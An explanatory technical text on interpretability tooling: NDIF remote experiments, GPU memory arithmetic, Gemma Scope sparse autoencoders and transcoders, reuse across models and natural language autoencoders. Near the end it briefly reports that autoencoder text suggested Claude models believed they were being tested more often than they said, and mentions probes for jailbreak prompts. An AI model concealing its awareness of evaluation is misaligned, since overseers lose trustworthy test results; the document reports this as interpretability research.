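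A researcher who wants others to rerun an analysis should record the exact versions of the analysis library, Transformers and PyTorch, as well as the numerical precision and attention implementation. If a separate package supplied the adapter, the researcher should record its version too, because the same loading call could otherwise use different code on another machine.

A model's name isn't enough to identify its weights, because a developer can upload new files under the same name. Hugging Face gives each revision a commit identifier, which the researcher can specify when loading the model. This also keeps the code the same for models such as Dream and EXAONE 3, which store their Python code in the same repository as their weights. A new revision of these models can change the forward pass even when the weights stay the same. The code in an old revision may still be incompatible with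 new libraries. Dream's code relies on a rotary-embedding function that Transformers 5 removed, so TransformerLens has to restore it before the model will load.

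## What does NDIF make possible on models too large to run locally?

NDIF, the remote service that works with nnsight, keeps large models loaded on a cluster in Illinois, where researchers can send experiments on models they can't load themselves. Many academic groups have hardware limits similar to those of the TransformerLens developers, who stopped verifying models at about 10 billion parameters because their hardware couldn't hold anything larger.

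### The memory a large model needs

At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with a billion parameters needs 2 GB for its weights.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

GPU servers usually have eight cards, so with 80 GB cards the 405-billion-parameter model needs a second server and software to split it across both. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

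Open-weight models have since grown well past a trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Latent Space (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, their weights would take 3.2 and 5.6 terabytes. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek's uses only 49 billion parameters per token. That saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

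Storing the weights at 4 bits each shrinks the 405-billion-parameter model to about 203 GB, which fits on three 80 GB cards. But rounding the weights also changes the activations, so the researcher is studying a slightly different model.

Saved activations also take up memory. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, has 126 layers and a residual stream of width 16,384. Saving the stream after every layer takes 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 4.1 MB per token, which is 132 GB for 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Attention weights take even more, because each of the 128 heads in a layer has an entry for every pair of tokens. Saving them all takes 32 GB for a single 1,000-token prompt, and more memory than the model itself for the batch of 32. Most experiments need far less, since saving the stream at the last token after one layer takes only 1 MB for all 32 prompts.

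### What researchers studied instead

To look for signs of this barrier in the literature, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers, taken from the bibliography of a 2024 survey. The median released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model under study in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times by 2024. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

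These figures show a gap but not its cause. Researchers have good reason to try a new method on GPT-2 first, and some questions don't need a bigger model. The sample also comes from one bibliography and ends in 2024. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a finding holds in the most capable open models needs a way to run them despite their memory requirements.

### What happens to a request

The researcher writes nearly the same nnsight code as for a local run. The landmark experiment on a large Llama model might look like this, with `rome` and `paris` standing for the two answers' token numbers:

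```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Louvre is in"):
        saved = model.model.layers[60].output[:, -1]

    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
        model.model.layers[60].output[:, -1] = saved
        logits = model.output.logits[:, -1]
        gap = (logits[0, rome] - logits[0, paris]).save()
```

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what the system does with it:

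1. The researcher's computer loads a "meta" version of the model, which has all the modules and tensor shapes but no weights.
2. nnsight serializes the experiment, meaning that it converts the experiment into a form it can send over the internet. NDIF's web server receives it and puts it in the queue for that model.
3. A large model is spread over many GPUs, each with a slice of the weights. The GPU process in charge receives the experiment and forwards a full copy to the others.
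4. The model runs on the prompt. When the experiment reads or changes an activation that is split across GPUs, NDIF assembles the whole tensor, runs the researcher's operations on it and splits it up again.
5. The server stores the saved values and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them.

Step 4 assembles the tensor, so `[:, -1]` selects the same numbers as it would on a single GPU. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know how NDIF has divided the model.

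The session in the first line sends both traces as one request, so the Louvre vector stays on the server and only `gap`, a single number, comes back. Without a session, she would have to download the vector and upload it again for the second trace. A sweep over 126 layers and five positions takes 630 patched runs, which can also go into one session and return 630 numbers.

In the 2024 design, the request contained the intervention graph as JSON, a plain text format. The request now contains code, which the server runs.

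### Sharing one copy

NDIF loads one copy of each model, which all users share. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, NDIF ran requests one at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. They planned to combine several users' prompts in one batch and give each experiment access only to its own rows.

In a test of the queue, between 1 and 100 simulated users shared Llama-3.1-8B on one 48 GB GPU. Each user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of a random layer. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. These requests were very light, whereas a long job would delay everyone behind it in the queue.

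Sharing a model is only acceptable if one user's experiment can't affect another's. Anthropic's Garcon ran whatever code its users sent, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's 2024 design avoided the need for separate copies by accepting only operations on an approved list and giving experiments no direct access to the weights.

NDIF doesn't let users change a shared model's weights, but they can reproduce the effect of changing a layer's matrix by editing the layer's output. To test what would happen if a matrix W became W + D, a researcher can add Dx to the layer's output, because (W + D)x = Wx + Dx. LoRA, a popular method for efficient fine-tuning, uses a D that is the product of two thin matrices, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include example code that trains one remotely. This design does not allow users to retrain all the weights of a shared model.

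According to NDIF, its current server can run each untrusted request in a fresh process, so leftovers from one experiment don't carry over to the next. NDIF warns that this is "not a security boundary", and the setting is off by default in the published server image and in installations from source. A university that sets up its own server from that image should switch the setting on, and should probably still admit only people it trusts.

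### Is it faster than a university cluster?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on NDIF and on a cluster node with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They used one batch of 32 sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The table gives some of their results, in seconds.

| Model | Own node: load | Own node: patch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
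| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT-13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

Patching was 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower on NDIF for every model because the request has to travel over the network. NDIF was still faster overall on the larger models because it had already loaded them. For a single batch on Llama-3.1-70B, the total time was 3.1 seconds with NDIF and 45.6 seconds on the researcher's own node.

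That advantage shrinks with every further batch, since the researcher loads the model on her own node only once. On these figures, the total time on her node matches NDIF's after 114 batches on Llama-3.1-70B and after nine on Llama-3.1-8B. A sweep over 80 layers and five positions of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 14 minutes on her node and 16 on NDIF, if she sent each batch separately and nobody else was in the queue.

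So a researcher who already has four H100s gains little speed from NDIF on a long job, but the 16 minutes matter to someone who has none. NDIF is also convenient for short, exploratory experiments, where loading the model would take longer than running it. The largest model in these timings has 70 billion parameters, so they don't measure speed at 405 billion.

### The comparison with Petals

Petals also lets users run models too large for their own machines. Volunteers each load a few layers of the model on their own GPUs, and the activations travel from one volunteer's machine to the next. A user who wants to change an activation has to download it, edit it and send it back, because Petals doesn't run experiment code on the volunteers' machines.

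Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one 48 GB card, connected to the user at about 60 MB per second. They took about the same time for plain inference. NDIF was much faster for activation patching because it calculated the logit difference on the server and sent back only that, whereas Petals had to send the hidden states in both directions.

This matters more for longer prompts. At a width of 8,192, the residual stream for 32 prompts of 20 tokens is 10 MB, and a round trip at 60 MB per second takes a third of a second. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, it is 524 MB, and the round trip takes over 17 seconds for each layer the user edits.

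The test used only one server, so it measured the overhead of sending activations to the user and back. It didn't measure the effects of running on a real Petals network, where activations also travel between volunteers' computers and some volunteers may disconnect.

### NDIF in 2026

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. Workbench, a browser application, lets them run experiments without writing code.

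NDIF's hosted models include Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. NDIF also hosts some of the DeepSeek-R1 models. Users can ask the service to load other models, including checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved partway through training.

NDIF says its hardware includes nodes with H200 and A40 GPUs. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with the usual eight cards would have 1,128 GB. Llama-3.1-405B would fit on one such server at 16 bits, leaving about 320 GB for activations and everything else. Of the largest recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit at 4 bits, needing 800 GB, but Kimi K3 would need 1,400 GB, more than one server holds.

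The US National Science Foundation (NSF) provides most of NDIF's funding. NDIF also uses computing time from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers and data (NSF, *NAIRR at 2 years*). NAIRR began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent and setting up an operations center for it. That makes NDIF's access to computing time more secure, although it doesn't guarantee NDIF a share.

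NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. Neither figure shows how many studies needed the remote service, because nnsight also runs on a user's own GPU. A paper that used it locally on GPT-2 may cite the same work as one that ran Llama-3.1-405B on Delta.

Groups with their own GPUs now also have faster tools, several of which build on vLLM, the fast inference program that nnsight wraps. *vLLM Lens* reports that its tool runs 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU, but adds that a planned version of nnsight closes the gap. The tool can also split a model over several machines, but it is less flexible than nnsight or TransformerLens.

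Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, released its own engine in August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, the engine finished one piece of text about seven times faster and gave the same outputs. It has 34 standard hook points and a calculator that suggests which GPUs to rent for a given model and set of hook points.

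Both sets of speed figures come from the tools' own developers. If they are accurate, they strengthen the case for running long jobs on rented or borrowed GPUs, but speed doesn't help a group that can't pay for enough memory to load the model.

### The European pilot

Because NDIF's server software is open, other institutions can build their own version. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues built one at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs (*eDIF*, 2025). From 12 May to 25 June 2025, they gave free access to 16 researchers from seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants.

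The server held three main models. GPT-2 small took one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took two and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took five, which filled all eight GPUs. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2, which needs about a quarter of a gigabyte at 16-bit precision, occupied one with 48 GB. The organizers also had to work out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

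Use grew to more than 700 requests in one day by late June, and the server processed most of them. However, models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several GPUs. Downloading saved activations could take up to 30 minutes, which roughly matches the earlier arithmetic, since 132 GB at 60 MB per second takes 37 minutes. Participants asked for functions that would run several steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them.

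Respondents rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. The published percentages would fit just six respondents, so they are weak evidence of how much time the service saves users in general.

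According to the request records, pilot participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single good GPU. Some participants may have been testing their code on small models first. Even so, the pilot is better evidence that researchers like not having to manage GPUs than that they were waiting for access to huge models. Their requests for new models were mixed, including compact Qwen and Gemma 3 models as well as larger ones.

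Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the system on a supercomputer at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, which had eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each. Moving from NVIDIA to AMD hardware took only small changes. The cluster's rules caused more trouble because they prohibited Docker, the packaging system that NDIF uses, and ended every job after a fixed time. Such a cluster is poorly suited to a service that keeps a model loaded for anyone who might need it, so even a university with plenty of GPUs may have to set some aside to offer one.

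After the pilot, the Ansbach server stayed open to selected users. The organizers were negotiating for access to H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University and considering European models such as Salamander, from Barcelona, and Teuken, from the Fraunhofer institute IIS.

### Depending on someone else's server

Researchers using NDIF can study only the models its operator makes available. Loading models on demand widens the choice, but only to models that fit on the operator's hardware and whose weights the operator may legally hold. This excludes closed models such as Claude unless their developers host the service themselves.

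A researcher using NDIF also depends on the software installed on its servers. An update to Transformers there could change what a layer returns, as version 4.54 did, even if nothing changes on her own computer. As a simple precaution, she can print the shape of each saved tensor, and she should record the server's software versions along with her own.

If NDIF closes or retires a model, researchers can still download the weights and the server code to check results obtained through it. But for Llama-3.1-405B, they would need 810 GB of GPU memory. The people most likely to have used NDIF are those without such hardware, so they are the least likely to be able to rerun their work without it. Publishing the key activations for a few prompts with the paper would at least let others check the later steps of the analysis on an ordinary computer.

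## What can be reused from a released suite of sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a lot of compute to train but are easy to copy, so a few groups train them for everyone else. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that many will stand for something recognizable, such as legal text or a particular city. Google DeepMind has released thousands of SAEs for its Gemma models. Anyone can download them, but each one works only on the kind of activation it was trained on.

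### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the type of SAE that DeepMind uses. An encoder turns an activation x, with n coordinates, into M latent values, where M is much larger than n:

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The JumpReLU function compares each value with a positive threshold θ, which the SAE learns separately for every latent. It keeps values above the threshold and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its latent's value:

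x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, L0, is the number of active (nonzero) latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. TopK SAEs, another common type, have no such penalty and keep only the K largest latent values.

A toy SAE takes activations of width 2 and has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder scores an activation by its dot product with each direction. Every threshold is 1, λ is 0.5, and the SAE has no biases.

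The activation (4, 0.5) gets scores of 4, 0.5 and −2.8. Only the first passes its threshold, so the reconstruction is 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 0). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty for one active latent is 0.5, for a loss of 0.75. Keeping the second latent would remove the error but add another penalty of 0.5, raising the loss to 1. The activation (−3, −4) gets scores of −3, −4 and 5, and the third latent reconstructs it exactly.

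### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one place. A transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output through a layer of sparse latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also train skip transcoders, which add a plain linear map from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The linear map handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is already linear, so the latents can specialize in the rest.

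Transcoders are useful for tracing circuits, the chains of steps that lead to a prediction. If the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear. Ignoring normalization, an active latent with value f_i and decoder direction d_i adds f_i(e_j · d_i) to the score of a later latent at the same position, where e_j is the later latent's row in the encoder. With f_i = 4, d_i = (1, 0) and e_j = (0.5, 0.2), the contribution is 2. Circuit-tracing software calculates these contributions for every pair of active latents on a prompt, then removes the latents that matter little for the chosen prediction to produce an attribution graph.

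One concept can be spread over several layers, and single-layer tools tend to record it as several latents. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to avoid this by training one set of latents to predict the MLP outputs of many layers. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for the residual stream at several layers. In McDougall and colleagues' crosscoders, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers to explain earlier ones. Both methods take a lot of compute because their decoders link pairs of layers. A CLT for a 26-layer model has 351 such pairs if each layer's latents write to that layer and all later ones, compared with 26 for a set of ordinary transcoders.

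### The first Gemma Scope

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, a suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma 2 models. Before then, most SAE work on modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the largest SAEs were for proprietary models. Gemma Scope covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

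The release holds over 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues report that training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes for a single site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Storing the activations still took fewer resources than running Gemma again for each SAE, though few university groups could do either.

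### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind released the second suite in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base version (trained only to predict text) and the chat version. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage and a total of over a trillion parameters in the trained tools.

The SAEs take activations from three places in each block: the combined output of the attention heads before the output matrix W_O is applied, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after the MLP. In the table, "width" means the number of latents.

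| Tool | Every layer | Four layers only |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Widths 16k and 262k | Widths from 16k to 262k, and 1M for the residual stream |
| Transcoders | Widths 16k and 262k | Widths from 16k to 262k |
| Crosscoders | None | One dictionary for all four layers, with widths from 65k to 1M |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B models only, with widths 262k and 524k | None |

The four layers are at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using residual-stream SAEs from these layers to study a behaviour, choosing those with 262k latents and about 30 to 60 active per token. For studying circuits, it recommends the skip transcoders for every layer, possibly at the smaller width to save computation.

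The training method differs from the 2024 one in a few ways. A Matryoshka loss requires the first few thousand latents to give a decent reconstruction by themselves, and requires the same of successively larger groups that include them, up to the full dictionary. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one applies. For example, a "city" latent might not fire on "Paris" because a "Paris" latent fires instead. The team also penalized latents that fire very often, and eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

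That penalty may have a drawback. Stolfo, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied frequently active latents and found that they often reflect something meaningful in the model. When they removed the directions these latents occupy, retrained SAEs stopped producing new ones, which suggests that the latents come from the model's activations and not just from a flaw in training. An SAE without such latents has to represent the same information in another way or lose it.

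McDougall and colleagues measure SAE quality by replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss rises. The loss rises more for residual-stream SAEs than for those at the other two sites. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first suite. They suggest that this happens because an MLP's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a poor reconstruction does limited damage. Both teams acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) gave attribution graphs with fewer latents than single-layer transcoders did, though the published comparison shows only one prompt.

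### What the software shares

SAELens, an open-source Python library, loads SAEs from many suites with the same code:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae, config, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post",
    sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_small",
)
latents = sae.encode(x)
```

Here x is an activation the researcher has already collected with TransformerLens, nnsight or a plain hook. The identifier here describes the file, though sometimes it's a TransformerLens hook name.

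An official example can name the wrong file. The sample code on Google's *Gemma Scope 2* card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model tries to load layer 12 from a folder that has only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, according to the table in McDougall and colleagues' paper. The example probably came from the 270-million-parameter model, whose four available layers include 12. Checking the configuration file that comes with each SAE takes a few seconds.

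Neuronpedia, which also released the engine described in the previous section, hosts a web page for each latent. The page shows the texts that activate the latent most strongly and a label that a language model generated from them. Users can browse more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data on the site. They can also use its software to steer models with latents and draw attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page announced work on circuit tracing for the new transcoders.

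Labels save researchers a lot of reading, but they are guesses. A good way to test a label is to show it to a language model with some new texts and ask which of them activate the latent. Adam Kruger's company ran a test of this kind on 3,000 latents, and only 35.8% of the labels passed (Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*). Anyone basing an argument on a particular latent should read its examples and try some texts of their own.

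### What is tied to one model

The same toy SAE shows why its weights don't carry over to another model. Suppose the other model represents the same thing slightly differently, so that its stream no longer contains (4, 0.5).

| Change to the stream | Activation | Active latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0.5) | First | 0.25 |
| Mean subtracted | (1.75, −1.75) | First, less than half as strong | 3.06 |
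| Scaled to a fifth | (0.8, 0.1) | None | 0.65 |
| Rotated by 90° | (−0.5, 4) | Second | 0.25 |

Rotation is the most misleading case here because the reconstruction error is unchanged, but the latent that fires has a different label. With thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary rotation would almost certainly ruin the reconstruction too, so in practice a high error usually reveals the problem. Separately trained models can't be expected to share coordinates, and they often have different widths, in which case the SAE can't run on the second model.

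TransformerLens's compatibility mode subtracts the mean from GPT-2's residual stream, so an SAE for GPT-2 works only with the processing options it was trained with. Gemma's residual-stream SAEs avoid this problem, but folding the norm's weights into the next layer can still cause problems for Gemma's transcoders, because they read the MLP's input just after the norm.

Sites with similar names can also differ. Gemma 2 has a second norm after each MLP, and DeepMind's MLP SAEs take the output of that norm as input. A researcher who hooks the MLP module gets the vector from before the norm. That vector has the right width, so the SAE will still run and return latents.

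DeepMind normalized the activations during training, because their size can vary by orders of magnitude between layers, and then built the scaling factor into the SAE's weights. Users should therefore pass in raw activations, since normalizing them first would apply the scaling twice.

How well an SAE can be reused also depends on its training text. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because the training text was mostly English. They also left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, because their activations can be far larger than those of other tokens.

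A researcher with a new model can therefore reuse most of the software but little of what it produced.

| Part of a release | On a new model |
|---|---|
| Loading and training code | Works once it can collect the activations |
| Training settings | A good starting point |
| Training text | Reusable, but the new model has to process it again |
| SAE and transcoder weights | Need retraining for each layer and site |
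| Labels and example texts | Need replacing along with the latents |
| Dashboards and circuit-tracing software | Work, but need the new weights |

DeepMind's own settings for training sparse autoencoders carried over well from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for Gemma 3 as the first team had used for Gemma 2.

Some of the weights may be a useful starting point for training an SAE on another model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit an affine map (a matrix and an offset) between the residual streams of two models of different sizes. They use it to convert the smaller model's SAE into one for the larger model, then continue training. This can halve the compute needed to train the larger SAE. The method still needs activations from both models on the same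 text, and someone has to check that the old labels still apply.

### From a base model to its chat version

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, so the two have the same architecture and similar weights. Using an SAE trained on one to analyze the other is therefore the most promising case for reuse without changes, but the results are mixed.

*SAEs usually transfer* reports that SAEs trained on a base model also worked on its chat version for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen 1.5 model. On Mistral's chat version, splicing in an SAE trained on that version raised the loss by 0.08, and the base model's SAE raised it by 0.10. The gap was wider in reconstructing activations, where the base SAE explained 61% of the variance and the chat SAE 69%. The experiment excluded a few activations with extreme norms, under 1% of the total, because they caused errors that spread through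 the model. The base SAE for the first Gemma 2B model failed on the chat version, whose weights had changed unusually far in chat training.

Lieberum and colleagues got better results with Gemma 2 9B. On text written by the chat model, the base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. The base SAEs again looked somewhat worse on reconstruction error than on loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how much the model uses its existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Those new features might be the interesting ones for a study of chat behaviour, and a small rise in average loss wouldn't show that the SAE had missed them.

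Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* that the base model's features stay relevant but that fine-tuning repurposes them. If so, a base SAE could reconstruct the chat model's activations well while some of its labels no longer fit, because they were written from the base model's behaviour.

Reuse failed far worse on Gemma 4. Andrew Tawfeek tested three base-model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 4 E4B, one of the family's smaller models (atawfeek, in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*). He measured variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

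| Layer | Base SAE on the chat model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1008 | 0.83 |
| 21 | −268 | 0.82 |
| 35 | −69 | 0.81 |

A score of −1008 means that the squared error was about a thousand times the variance of the activations. Extreme tokens didn't explain this, since the scores stayed about the same when he excluded them. He then continued training each SAE on the chat model with about 25 million tokens, roughly a fortieth of the billion originally used for each, and the scores recovered.

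These are one person's results from a single run per layer, and he hasn't yet measured the effect on the model's loss. In layer 21, about 15,000 of the 65,536 latents never fired in his test, partly because of a training mistake he describes on the page. But the failure is too large for these limitations to cast doubt on it.

For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind trained SAEs on both the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, which avoids the question of whether base SAEs can be reused on chat models. It started the chat SAEs from the base SAEs and continued training them on Gemma 3's answers to real users' prompts. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) study crosscoders, which compare the base and chat models directly by using one dictionary for both. Each latent in the dictionary has a direction in each model.

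### Gemma 4 and other families

Google doesn't appear to have released a suite of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still described the tools for Gemma 3, and Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation listed only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in August.

Volunteers and small organizations have filled part of the gap. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* includes an SAE for a middle layer of the 31-billion-parameter model, as well as the E4B SAEs that Tawfeek adapted. *gemma-loupe*, by rhizomatous, covers all 35 text layers of the smaller E2B model, with 49,152 latents per layer. Its SAEs were trained only on English text, and it has none for the model's image and audio layers. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* is a project to cover the same text layers in E2B's chat version, with each layer published as its training finishes. Kruger released SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31-billion-parameter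 model, with about 104 GB of weights. He labelled 50 latents in each layer, roughly one in 860.

A researcher can use these autoencoders to find latents in Gemma 4, but not to draw the attribution graphs that Gemma Scope 2 allows, because those graphs need transcoders for every layer. The releases also differ in format. The E2B set loads with the sparsify library, and Tawfeek's sample code checks whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor, the difference that caused trouble in Transformers 4.54.

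SAEs for most other families cover only a single layer. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 recent SAEs on Neuronpedia for Gemma 4, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and AI2's Olmo 3. Each is for one layer near the middle of its model. Three of them come from Qwen-Scope, a larger suite for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, some of which are mixture-of-experts models.

Within months, a model family can gain new models that an existing suite doesn't cover. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a new set that one user made for a later Qwen model, with an SAE for each of its 64 layers. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of code, far fewer than the billions used for Gemma Scope. A checkpoint from 50 million tokens does better on the model's "thinking" text, so the extra training on code seems to have made the SAEs less general.

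### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which represents an activation as a passage of English instead of a list of latents. An NLA consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor approximates the original activation from that text alone. Anthropic trained the two models together with reinforcement learning, rewarding text that led to a good reconstruction.

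Text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is much easier to read than a list of active latents. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of a couplet with "rabbit" before it reached that word. During safety tests, NLA text also suggested that Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they said so.

Outsiders can't repeat those experiments on Claude, but Anthropic also released training code and finished NLAs for open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Neuronpedia runs two of them, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Like an SAE, each NLA belongs to one layer of one model. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, invite researchers to train others, and one contributor has used a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory to make one for Gemma 4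 E2B.

NLAs can also confabulate, meaning the text includes things that aren't true of the activation. Training rewards a good reconstruction, and a passage can contain enough correct information to produce one while still getting a detail wrong. Lin and Chanin ask for a reliable benchmark, since none exists yet.

They also tried passing an SAE latent's direction to the verbalizer as if it were an activation. Sometimes this gave a reasonable label, at a lower cost than asking a frontier model to read the example texts. They say they don't know why it works. Another contributor, Francesco Zaffino, has mapped activations between two models and then used one model's NLA to describe the other's latents. This could make it possible to use an existing NLA on a model family that doesn't have its own.

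### Are SAEs useful enough to justify the cost?

DeepMind's interpretability team had become somewhat less enthusiastic about SAEs before it released the second suite. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in user prompts. They compared a linear probe, which computes w · x + b from the activation x and learns w and b from labelled examples, with an SAE probe, which does the same using a few SAE latents in place of x. The team hoped that the SAE probe would cope better with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

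The ordinary probes did better, scored nearly perfectly, and need very little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison, looking for conditions that should favour SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes didn't consistently beat the baselines there either. Newer designs with lower reconstruction error didn't necessarily do better on these tasks, so the scores published with a suite may be a poor guide to how useful its SAEs are.

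Probes need labelled examples of something the researcher already suspects, whereas an SAE can reveal something she hadn't thought of. This is a fair objection to the harmful-intent test, but Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. SAEs looked promising until simple methods gave similar results. They don't rule out that SAEs help elsewhere.

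The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 acknowledges the change in priorities and expresses hope that the suite will still be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues are less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour. Their list of open problems includes finding tasks on which SAEs can be measured against simple baselines. The reply therefore mostly accepts the negative results and argues for using existing SAEs, which is easier to justify than training new ones.

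Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the result (Transformer Circuits Thread). With 50 active latents per token, a 500-token answer gives 25,000 activations to read, while the averaged version gives about 50. This method requires a new SAE, because one made for single tokens wasn't trained on averages.

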